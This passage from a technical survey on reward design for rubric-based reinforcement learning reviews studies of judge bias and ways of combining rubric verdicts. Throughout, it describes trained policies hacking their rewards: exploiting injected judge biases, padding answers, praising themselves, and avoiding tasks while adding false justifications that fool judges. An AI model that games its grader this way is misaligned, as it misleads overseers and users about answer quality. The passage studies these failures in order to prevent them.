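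These failures suggest changes to the rubric as well as to the judge. A designer can split a compound criterion into separate ones, write "states explicitly" where an implication is not enough, and name the exact claim instead of the topic. But splitting lets the policy earn points for one part without the other. If half of a warning is useless or misleading, it is better to keep the criterion whole and use a judge that checks both halves.

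When a criterion is a penalty, the same habits of reading implied claims into an answer and accepting part of a compound criterion will tend to make a judge report faults that are not there. The false-credit figures for GPT-4o-mini therefore cannot be used to estimate how many penalties it misses.

### Which biases a policy finds first

In an ordinary run, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases the policy is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* solves this by adding a known bias to the judge. The environment, called CHERRL, uses one judge to score the answer against the rubric and another to look for a particular feature, such as certain words. The policy's reward is

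$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus (0.5 in the main runs). Since the researchers record both scores, they can see when the reward starts to rise without the clean score.

They trained Qwen3-4B with each of four biases on both HealthBench and VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. The biases favored specific words, a particular output format, blessing phrases, and self-praise in the answer. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. The policy did not exploit the blessing phrases on VerInstruct or the format on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely produced them there.

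The paper defines a bias's discoverability as how easily a policy finds it, and measures this by the step at which hacking starts. For each bias, it also calculates an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in answers that did the task well.

| Dataset | Feature the judge favors | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking starts |
|---|---|---|---|
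| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| VerInstruct | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

On both datasets, the policy found a bias sooner if good answers already tended to have the feature it rewarded. This fits how GRPO works, since an update that reinforces a good answer also reinforces its incidental features. Six runs are too few to generalize from, but the order in which the policy found the biases stayed the same when the researchers varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0.

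Exploitability is how quickly the policy increases the behavior after finding it. In five of the six runs, the behavior spread rapidly in the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the output format, which Qwen3-4B produced in only 66% of attempts when asked directly, compared with 95% to 100% for the other three features. A larger bonus did not speed up its spread. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers at every value of $\alpha$.

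Some of these biases did more harm than others. Training on HealthBench with the clean judge raised the policy's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. With a judge biased towards specific words, the score rose only to 44.4, and with a judge biased towards self-praise, it fell to 36.1. The self-praise bias was the most damaging and also took the longest to find, so a short trial run would have missed it.

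CHERRL adds bonuses, so it models false credit. A missed penalty can work the same way if the judge overlooks a fault more often when some other feature is present. Suppose a judge catches 80% of plain false claims but only 30% of those with a citation. Adding a citation to a false claim then lowers the expected penalty by half of the full penalty, or 1 point for N1. If the results for bonuses carry over, the policy will first learn to hide faults with features that are already common in good answers, such as citations and disclaimers.

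### Judges that reason before scoring

Having the judge reason before it scores an answer seems a natural way to avoid hasty verdicts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* by training policies against reasoning and non-reasoning judges. The judges gave each answer a single score from 0 to 9 instead of checking weighted criteria, so the results apply only indirectly to rubrics.

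The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and had it score answers to about 100,000 instructions. They then trained small Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score directly, while the reasoning judges also learned to imitate the reasoning that GPT-OSS-120B wrote before each score.

After this training, the two kinds of judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B almost equally well on a fixed set of answers, but they affected the policies very differently. With a non-reasoning judge, the policy's training reward kept rising while the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave it began to fall. With a reasoning judge, the scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose to a high level. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters did better by this measure than a non-reasoning one with 14 billion.

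When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies had earned their high scores by avoiding the task and adding false justifications that the judges accepted. This also worked on judges that were not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models. The judges' instructions already included a rule against such outputs.

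Policies trained with reasoning judges had fewer easy ways to raise their reward, but enough training still produced one that also earned undeserved high scores from the reference judge. Liu and colleagues also gave the non-reasoning judges rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B, but training with these judges still didn't produce strong policies. Reasoning helped only when the judge had been trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, and longer reasoning helped more.

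A rubric should make that deception harder, because an answer that avoids the task meets few specific positive criteria. But an answer can still get undeserved credit on a rubric by making claims about itself. In Wang and colleagues' work, a policy that praised its answers as complete lost half its score when the judge was told to ignore such claims.

### When a cheap judge is enough

Plesner and colleagues provide evidence that the choice of judge often matters less than these results suggest. They trained Qwen3 policies with true negative weights on HealthBench and on PRBench's legal and financial questions. They tested 52 candidate judges and chose 12 for training. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 then graded the trained policies' answers to held-out prompts, and the researchers averaged the three models' scores.

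The table shows some of the judges, with the policies' scores on hard HealthBench prompts. F1 measures agreement with the reference judges on the criteria that hold.

| Training judge | F1 | 8-billion policy | 4-billion policy | 1.7-billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.79 | 0.31 | – | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
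| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

On these prompts, Gemma 4 26B, an inexpensive open model, trained policies about as good as those trained with any other judge. Across all three subjects, the 8-billion-parameter policies trained with it scored on average 0.01 below the best judge's and captured 95% of the available improvement. Grading with Gemma cost about $0.45 per 1,000 answers, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6. No policy was trained with Claude Opus 4.6, so these results don't show whether it would train equally good policies.

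Training with very weak judges harmed some policies. LFM2 24B agreed with the references little better than chance, and the two smaller policies trained with it ended up worse than the untrained models. The smallest policy's answers shrank to about one token. But agreement with the references did not predict every failure. Qwen3 8B had the same F1 as Gemma 4 26B, yet all three policies trained with it ended up worse than the untrained models, and the researchers could not determine why.

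Not every inexpensive judge is good enough. On a mix of hard and ordinary HealthBench prompts, the 1.7-billion-parameter policy scored 0.29 before training. Of the 11 judges used to train it, only the two Gemma judges and Gemini 3 Flash raised that score, and seven lowered it.

These results seem to conflict with those of Mahmoud and colleagues, whose weak judge led to growing exploitation. One likely reason is that Plesner and colleagues trained for less time, grading about 96,000 answers per HealthBench run, compared with about a million in each of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs. After 50 steps, or roughly 105,000 graded answers, the policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the weak and strong judges had almost identical HealthBench scores (0.2445 and 0.2447). The difference grew to 0.039 by step 450. If they had stopped after 50 steps, the weak judge would have seemed just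 as good as the strong one.

The studies also measured different things. Plesner and colleagues evaluated their policies with the same kind of rubric they used in training. Their reference judges can correct false credit but cannot deduct points for faults the rubrics leave out. A judge could therefore do well in this comparison and still train a policy that writes worse answers, as GPT-OSS-120B did for Mahmoud and colleagues in medicine.

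The PRBench runs show signs of this risk. The average answer grew from about 1,900 tokens in law and 2,400 in finance to about 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. By the end, between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off at the limit. This happened with every training judge, even though the rubrics had negative weights. The researchers did not test for reward hacking and do not claim to know whether the extra text was useful.

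The results are compatible if a cheap judge is good enough for a short run on a sound rubric but becomes less reliable in longer training. Nobody has tested this directly by training with Plesner and colleagues' judges for as long as Mahmoud and colleagues trained. The two studies also used different policies, rubrics and judges, and neither repeated its runs with different random seeds, so small differences between judges may be due to chance.

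### Errors that judges share

A reference judge can reveal only the errors that it does not share with the training judge. Liu and colleagues found deceptive answers that fooled the training judge, the reference judge and GPT-4.1, so the scores did not reveal the deception. Using a reference judge from another company makes shared errors less likely but does not rule them out.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured how often judges make the same mistakes. It compared ordinary language-model judges with two classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. All the judges graded 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion that people had already graded.

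The researchers examined the errors each classifier made most confidently. On Jev's errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. On the Decider's, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors nearly as often. Combining several judges' verdicts was not significantly more accurate than using the best judge alone.

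These figures come from criteria with graded scales, and some of the apparent errors may reflect unclear criteria. Where several people graded the same item, they disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. On HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 24.8%. The study did not train a policy, so it does not show that a trained policy would exploit these shared errors.

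If the training judges and reference judges overlook the same faults, the measured exploitation rate will be too low. Agreement within a panel does not protect against this. In the three-judge panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues, each judge agreed with the majority of the other two on at least 95% of verdicts, but the judges' macro-F1 against experts, on a different set of answers, was only about 80. Experts who settle only the disagreements between judges will never find the errors that all the judges make, so they should also grade a random sample of the verdicts on which the judges agree.

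### Graded scales and penalties

Some rubrics have the judge give a grade instead of a yes or no. If the whole reward is one grade, changing the scale from 0–9 to 1–10 or 0–90 has no direct effect on GRPO, because shifting or rescaling every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. But in a weighted sum, a criterion graded from 0 to 10 counts ten times as much as one graded from 0 to 1 with the same weight, unless the designer rescales it.

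The form of the scale may also change the judge's decisions. Rao and Callison-Burch had the same classifiers either choose a labeled level or estimate an average level, which the researchers then rounded. On one set of dialogue turns, Jev matched the human grade 56.2% of the time when it chose a label and 66.7% when it estimated the level. On a set of assistant replies, the Decider did better choosing a label (63.1%) than estimating the level (55.3%). The test compared answer formats and didn't cover renumbering the scale, but it suggests that a designer should keep the scale fixed when comparing judges and recheck the judge after changing it.

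There is much less evidence about penalties. The error rates from Mahmoud and colleagues cover only positive weights, and the agreement figures from Plesner and colleagues combine positive and negative weights. A judge that misses every fault can still have high combined agreement. If a fifth of the criteria are penalties and the policy triggers a tenth of those, only 2% of all verdicts concern a fault that is present. Missing all of them would lower agreement by two percentage points, which is less than the difference between many of the judges in the comparison.

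A designer could therefore use a cheap judge for the positive criteria and a better one for the penalties. At the prices Plesner and colleagues recorded, grading 96,000 answers would cost about $43 with Gemma 4 26B and $12,800 with Claude Opus 4.6. Sending only two penalties per answer to Claude Opus 4.6, one at a time, would add about $2,200 to the Gemma bill. Sending the second judge only the cheap judge's low-confidence verdicts would cost less, but the cheap judge's high-confidence errors would remain. When Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this arrangement with inexpensive language models as the second judge, it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

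A more expensive judge may not catch more faults. Before paying for one, the designer should compare its $d - f$ with the cheaper judge's on the same faulty and clean answers, as labeled by experts.

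## Combining verdicts so that a fault cannot be bought back

Answers A and B score equally even if the judge makes no mistakes, because in a weighted sum, points from other criteria offset B's false reassurance and padding. A designer can prevent this by changing how the reward combines the verdicts, usually so that one failure cancels credit that a sum would have given, but then one wrong verdict cancels the same credit.

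### Vetoes

A veto cancels the reward when the judge finds a named fault. With $V = 1$ if the judge finds the fault and 0 otherwise, the simplest version is

$$R_{\text{veto}} = (1 - V)\,\frac{S}{P}$$

If N1 (a false claim) is a veto, B's score falls from 0.67 to 0, while A's stays at 0.67. In the group of five answers, B's advantage drops from +0.80 to −1.17.

A veto works like a penalty as large as everything else the answer has earned. Suppose that a clean answer has $b$ points and that the fault would add $G$. The veto deters the fault, on average, if

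$$(1 - f)\,b > (1 - d)(b + G)$$

where $d$ is again the judge's detection rate and $f$ its false-alarm rate. When the judge misses B's false claim, B has 10 points, because it still loses 2 for padding. With $f$ at 10%, A has the higher expected reward as long as the judge catches more than 28% of false claims. Ordinary penalties would have to total more than 10 points to separate A and B with a judge that catches half of the faults.

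The protection is weakest for low-scoring answers, because they have few points to lose. If an answer has 1 point and an invented fact would add 4 more, the judge has to catch the fault more than 80% of the time to deter it, even if the judge never raises a false alarm.

False alarms also do more damage under a veto. A judge that wrongly fires the veto on 10% of clean answers cuts A's expected reward from 0.67 to 0.60, and the whole loss falls on the one answer in ten that is wrongly vetoed. A group of 16 clean answers has an 81% chance of including at least one false alarm. If the errors are random, they mostly add noise to training. If they cluster on a subject, for example on any answer that mentions taking ibuprofen with food, the policy learns to avoid that subject, including true and useful statements about it.

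A veto also increases the reward for disguising a fault. Wording B's false claim so that the judge missed it would raise B's score by 2 points under the weighted sum and by 10 under the veto.

The formula has a flaw when scores can be negative. Answer F, which consists only of a false reassurance, has a signed score of −0.17, and multiplying that by zero raises it to zero, the score of a refusal. The veto should therefore remove only positive reward, so that F stays at −0.17.

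### Removing only positive reward

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of one-sided veto to train image generators. Its main reward comes from a model that predicts which images people prefer. It also rewards images for including what the prompt requests and, on prompts that call for strict adherence, for leaving out what the prompt doesn't request.

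They examined 205 failures of a model trained on these rewards and found two habits that the preference model had encouraged. The policy added garbled text that nobody had requested, and it made images look like photographs when the prompt specified another style. A judge model then checked new images for both habits. If $z$ is an image's preference reward, measured from the average of the training batch, the reward after the check is

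$$\bar{z} = z - V \max(z, 0)$$

A faulty image loses any above-average preference reward and keeps a below-average one. Avoiding the fault earns nothing.

This is milder than setting the whole reward to zero. If the same rule applied to the warfarin scores, with the group average of 5.6 points as the reference, B would drop from 8 points to 5.6. Its advantage would fall from +0.80 to +0.17, so training would still reinforce B, but only slightly.

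The researchers compared the veto with a version that added a reward for avoiding the faults to the total. They trained FLUX.2-dev, an open image model, with two preference models, and used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare the resulting images with the untrained model's.

| Use of the fault checks | Win rate, Arena preference model | Win rate, PickScore preference model |
|---|---|---|
| No fault checks | 0.642 | 0.581 |
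| Added to the total | 0.526 | 0.419 |
| One-sided veto | 0.635 | 0.571 |

The veto did much better than the added reward but no better than leaving the checks out. However, it changed what the policy was good at. With the Arena preference model, clean text accounted for 9% of the wins after training with the veto and 3% without it. All figures come from a single random seed.

Ban and colleagues attribute the veto's advantage to its one-sidedness, arguing that a reward for passing the checks becomes a new target to exploit. But the update here compares images for the same prompt, so rewarding the absence of a fault has the same effect as penalizing its presence. The size of the penalty may matter more. The other rewards are standardized, and if the added one was too, a fault found in 5% of images would lower the reward by about 4.6 standard deviations, whereas the veto never removes more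 than the preference model gave.

Each check must also apply only where the habit it detects is a fault, since a photographic look is correct if the prompt requests a photograph. A language model labeled in advance which checks applied to each prompt. Without these labels, the win rate fell from 0.635 to 0.559 with the Arena preference model, though it hardly changed with PickScore (0.571 against 0.570). Similarly, the history of warfarin is padding for someone with a sore back but not for someone asking where the drug came from.

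Other methods cancel different parts of the reward. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which covers questions about images, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and for all the positive criteria. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, divides the rubric into dimensions, and violating a strict criterion gives a penalty score only to the dimension containing that criterion. This limits the damage from a false alarm, but scores on the other dimensions can make up for the violation.

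### Adding vetoes when hacking appears

A designer can only veto faults that are already on a list. *CARE* (Li, Song et al., 2026) extends the list during training. Before training begins, GPT-4.1 writes a reference answer to each prompt, given the rubric. During training, a judge model compares the policy's highest-scoring answer with this reference and looks for criteria that the policy has met in wording but not in intent. If it finds one, it rewrites the criterion or adds a constraint against the trick. If it finds none, it turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a new or more precise criterion.

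In one case, the user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the output be a script. The policy wrote Python code. The method added a constraint that the script be a sports announcement and not a program.

The ordinary reward $r(y)$ is the share of criteria that answer $y$ meets, all with equal positive weight. The added constraints are worded so that "yes" means the answer complies, and they multiply the reward:

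$$r_{\text{veto}}(y) = r(y) \prod_{k} c_k(y)$$

Here $c_k(y)$ is 1 if the answer respects constraint $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, so one violation sets the reward to zero. A new constraint takes effect when its prompt next comes up, about 94 steps later.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 9,000 prompts with several versions of the method. The table gives results on three instruction-following tests, where higher is better. The versions in the middle three rows leave out the step that sharpens criteria when no hacking appears.

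| Reward | Arena-Hard-2.0 | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubrics | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| Constraints averaged into the score | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| Constraints enforced by veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Constraints enforced by veto, no reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |
| Full method | 10.7 | 83.9 | 3.15 |

The veto did better than averaging on all three tests. Averaging lets the policy make up for a violation by scoring well elsewhere. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because each run generated its own constraints in response to its own policy.

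The fourth row shows how much a veto depends on the quality of the constraints. Other frontier models agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions when it had a reference answer, but only 65.3% when it had to detect hacking without one. Training with those less reliable constraints produced a policy that did worse than one trained with an ordinary rubric on two of the three tests.

Vetoes were also not the main source of improvement on Arena-Hard. A policy trained with sharpened criteria but no anti-hacking constraints scored 9.3, close to the full method's 10.7. But its win rate against the reference answers peaked around step 200 of 300 and then declined, while the full method's was still rising at the end. The constraints may therefore matter more the longer training lasts.

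### Requiring the essential criterion

A veto on N1 doesn't change the score of answer C, which makes no false claim but omits the warning. To penalize that omission fully, the designer needs a gate, which gives credit for the rest of the answer only if the answer meets an essential criterion. The template that Gunjal and colleagues gave their rubric-writing models defines an essential criterion as one whose omission "invalidates the response". A weighted sum doesn't enforce that definition, since C loses 5 points for omitting the warning and keeps the other 7.

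Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, enforce it for questions about images. Their rubrics have no negative weights, and the judge can give a criterion full, partial or no credit. The reward is zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and otherwise it is the usual weighted sum. With P1 as the only essential criterion, C drops from 0.58 to 0, and D, which contains only the warning, keeps 0.42.

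A gate increases what an answer gains from false credit. If the judge accepts "ask a pharmacist" as the warning, C gains 5 points under the sum but all 12 under the gate. The gate can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from. If only 1% of its answers contain the warning, every answer scores zero in 85% of groups of 16. Under a sum, the policy could still learn from the other criteria in those groups.

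Where a task has a final answer that can be checked, correctness can serve as the gate. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongTraceRL*, train models on questions that require eight steps of reasoning through documents totaling about 128,000 tokens. The rubric lists the people, places and things along the path to the answer, and the rubric score is the share of them that the response mentions. Scores are divided by the highest in the group. If $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $r_{\text{rub}}$ is the rubric score, then

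$$r = \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{out}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{rub}} & \text{if the final answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.3$. A response can't earn anything by listing names from the documents and then guessing wrong.

With this rule, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.0 on five tests of reasoning over long texts, up from 53.3 before training. It averaged 57.1 when wrong answers could also earn rubric points, and 53.7 when training did not use the rubric. The version that gave rubric points to wrong answers had the higher total reward during training, but it found fewer correct answers and mentioned fewer of the listed names. It scored slightly higher than the version with the rule on one of the five tests.

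Lin and colleagues also observed that the gate limited response length. Around step 120, many responses reached the maximum of 32,000 tokens before giving an answer and so received no reward, and the policy returned to shorter responses for a time. The warfarin prompt has no final answer that a program could check, so P1 would have to serve as the gate, which would then be subject to the judge's errors.

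### Groups of criteria that must all hold

Vetoes and gates need someone to decide which criteria are critical. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a method, ProRubric, that instead divides the whole rubric into two to five groups and pays for a group only if every criterion in it holds. For criterion $i$, let $q_i = 1$ if the answer complies, which for a penalty criterion means that the fault is absent. Let $W_k$ be the total size of the weights in group $k$, penalties included, and $W$ the total for the whole rubric. The reward is then

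$$R_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{W} \sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i$$

Suppose P1, P2 and N2 form one group, so that the answer must give the warning, explain the risk and not bury either. The group's weight is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10. The other criteria, P3, P4, P5 and N1, form a second group with a weight of 6.

A completes the first group and scores 10/16, or 0.63. B has a fault in each group and scores 0. C completes only the second group, for 6/16, or 0.38. D gives the warning without the explanation, so it completes neither group and scores 0.

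C therefore still beats D, because the reward adds up the groups and C can make up for missing one by completing the other. Making P1 a gate would fix this. Adding the gate to the grouped reward would cut C to 0, the same as D, and adding it to the ordinary sum would leave D ahead by 0.42 to 0.

Grouping changes how much each criterion adds to the expected reward. If the criteria hold independently, raising the chance of meeting one of them adds the size of that increase, multiplied by the group's share of the total weight and by the chance that all the others in the group hold. Suppose that P2 holds in 80% of answers, P3 in 50% and P4 in 30%, and that each fault is absent from 90%. Giving the warning in 70% of answers instead of 60% then adds 0.045 to the expected reward, and suggesting a pharmacist in every answer instead of in 10% of them adds 0.046. Under the weighted sum, adding the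 stock sentence about the pharmacist raised the reward almost twice as much as giving the warning more often.

In practice, ProRubric uses a language model to rewrite each group as a short description, and the judge returns one verdict on the whole group instead of separate verdicts to be multiplied. Each description ends with a failure clause, which lists conditions that make the answer fail the group whatever else it contains. A clause for the first warfarin group might read "Fails if other material comes before the warning".

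*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a real example from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The method combines 32 criteria into four weighted groups: recognizing the emergency (59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails to recognize the emergency but completes the other three groups still earns 75% of the reward. Most of the conditions in the failure clauses are omissions, such as leaving out CT imaging or a closing summary, which a policy can avoid only by writing more.

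### What the grouping experiments found

The paper compares several ways of combining the verdicts by training Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with the all-positive medical rubrics. As before, the two HealthBench scores measure appropriateness, using the physicians' consensus criteria, and coverage, using the prompt-specific criteria. Each row for a trained model averages three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Length (characters) |
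|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with four grades per group | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |

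Every alternative did better than the weighted sum without losing coverage. But the experiment doesn't show that a strict all-or-nothing rule is necessary. Letting the judge read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10 worked as well as ProRubric, and its results varied less between runs (a standard deviation of 0.1 points against 2.7). Partial credit for each group also worked about as well. In all of these versions, the judge no longer scores each criterion alone, so a policy can't earn a fixed reward for each item it mentions.

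Tests on edited answers before training support this explanation. Naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, but changed the grouped reward by −0.3, the holistic score by +1.4 and ProRubric's reward by +2.2. However, deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.8 points under plain grouping and 2.2 under ProRubric, while harmless rewording moved each reward by about one point. None of these rewards penalizes the loss of the most important sentence as a gate would.

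The experiment doesn't show a clear benefit from the failure clauses. Removing them lowered the score by 2.3 points, about as much as ProRubric's results varied from run to run. Some clauses may also have remained, because the test removed only those found by a search for standard phrases. A second judge, GPT-5.6-luna, also scored every alternative it judged above the weighted sum, but it scored plain grouping (22.4) above ProRubric (20.3), so the order among the alternatives is uncertain.

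None of them brought the policy back to the untrained model's 54.1. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's trained medical policy to the untrained model in about two thirds of the comparisons it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%. The paper attributes the remaining loss to the sum across groups, which still rewards added material.

Two additions reduced the loss further. The general criterion on scope and suitability raised appropriateness to 43.1 with ProRubric and 44.1 with the holistic score. The second addition, which the main runs did not use, was a penalty for drifting from the untrained model. With a small penalty, ProRubric reached 48.0 with answers of 4,900 characters, while the weighted sum stayed at 27.9. The penalty also lowered coverage, from 35.0 to 30.5 for ProRubric.

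In science, by contrast, plain grouping and holistic scoring each recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points that the weighted sum lost on four general criteria, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. According to the paper, this is because science criteria describe whole derivations, and checking several at once in their original wording overloads the judge.

Polarity errors may be another reason, though the paper does not test this. A weight that is wrongly negative, like the one on the boric acid pitfall, takes only a point or two off a good answer's score under a weighted sum, but under grouping the answer appears to commit the fault and loses the whole group. A language model rewriting the groups could correct the error.

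The version with a single group shows that grading can be too strict. In 63% to 66% of its sampled groups of answers, every answer received the same reward, so about two thirds of the grading produced no update. Appropriateness was no lower, but coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups.

Strict groups also compound the judge's errors if the designer computes them from separate verdicts. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that an answer meets, an answer that meets all eight criteria in a group will pass the group only 66% of the time.

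### Discounting credit when a prerequisite is missing

The reward can take a middle course between a plain sum and a strict gate by discounting credit for a criterion when the answer fails another criterion it depends on. For example, naming a warning sign of bleeding earns less credit if the answer never warns about the combination. A penalty can also be conditional, since an answer can bury the warning (N2) only if it gives one. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to mark the dependencies between criteria in a rubric before training starts.

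If $p_i$ is the judge's estimate that criterion $i$ holds, the method replaces it with

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left(\hat{q}_j + (1 - \hat{q}_j)\,\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

where the product runs over the prerequisites $j$ of criterion $i$. The number $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that survives when the prerequisite is missing. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion applies only if the other holds. The reward is the usual signed sum with $\hat{q}_i$ in place of the verdicts.

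If P1 is a strong prerequisite for the other four positive criteria, C keeps 20% of its 7 points and scores 0.12, below D's 0.42. B still scores 0.67 because it contains the warning. To lower B's score, the designer would have to turn N1 into a positive requirement, such as "Every claim about ibuprofen is true", and make that a prerequisite as well.

The researchers trained two policies, using actual negative weights where the rubrics had them, and averaged the results over benchmarks in medicine, writing and law.

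| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Discounted credit | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Strict gates did worse than no gates. The researchers suggest that when the judge is noisy, strict gates remove credit that answers deserve. The training judge was Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the rubrics in the medical benchmark had almost as many dependencies (10.9) as criteria (11.5). This is strong evidence against placing many strict gates on a weak judge's verdicts, but much weaker evidence against a single veto for a serious fault that the judge detects well.

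A simpler method produced about half the gain. Writing the conditions into the text of each criterion, while keeping the weighted sum, raised the average over both policies from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for discounted credit. A designer could do the same by rewording P4 as "Warns against the combination and lists warning signs of bleeding".

All the benchmark scores come from rubrics, so they can't show whether the answers became padded in ways the rubrics ignore. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs, people preferred the policy trained with discounted credit to the one trained with the weighted sum 72.9% of the time, excluding ties. They judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether the facts were right.

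### Choosing a rule

The choice depends first on the judge's false-alarm rate. The table shows how many clean answers keep their reward when several vetoes have the same false-alarm rate and make independent errors.

| Number of vetoes | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 97% | 86% | 73% |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 35% |

A designer should therefore keep vetoes for a few faults that make an answer worthless or dangerous. If the false-alarm rate is 10%, even three vetoes are too many for most purposes. Requiring a second judge to confirm the fault lowers the rate, but by less than it would if the judges' errors were independent, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. For vaguer faults such as padding, a deduction does less damage than a veto when the judge is wrong.

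The rule must also preserve the learning signal, which disappears when every answer in a group gets the same reward. Before training, the designer can sample answers from the untrained policy, apply the rule and count the groups with uniform rewards. If each answer has a 5% chance of earning any reward, every answer scores zero in 66% of groups of eight and 44% of groups of 16. At a 20% chance, these shares fall to 17% and 3%. If too many groups are uniform, the designer can reduce credit instead of cancelling it, split a large group of criteria, sample more answers per prompt, or postpone the gate until the policy meets the essential criterion more often.

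For long rubrics where most criteria reward mentioning something, holistic scoring is a sensible first alternative to adding up the criterion scores. It matched ProRubric in medicine without any rewriting, although it doesn't show the designer which criterion failed. For short rubrics with a clear order of importance, it is easier to treat one or two criteria specially and add up the rest.

In the table below, vetoes and gates remove only positive reward. The last row combines a veto on N1 with a soft gate on P1 that keeps 20% of the other points when the warning is missing.

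| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Veto on N1 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Gate on P1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Two groups | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Veto on N1, soft gate on P1 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.17 |

Only the last rule ranks the short, correct answer first, the bare warning second and the accurate answer without a warning third, while scoring the false reassurance below a refusal. None of the experiments above tested this combination. The rule makes the reward depend heavily on two of the seven verdicts, so a designer with a limited budget could send only those two to a better judge.

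## Charging for unnecessary and false content

Penalties, vetoes and gates act only on listed faults, and no rubric author can list every digression or false claim that a policy might write. FORK, a reward that Ryu and colleagues proposed in October 2026, instead has a judge check whether each sentence is true and contributes something the rubric asks for. A sentence that fails either test lowers the reward.

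FORK thus rewards precision as well as coverage. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) shows what can happen when a reward omits precision. Researchers trained a model to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools, and rewarded it only for making the calls on a reference list. The model made 18.33 calls per question when 3.15 were needed, and in 97% of attempts it used up its allowance without answering. Adding a precision term to the reward prevented this.

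### How FORK scores an answer

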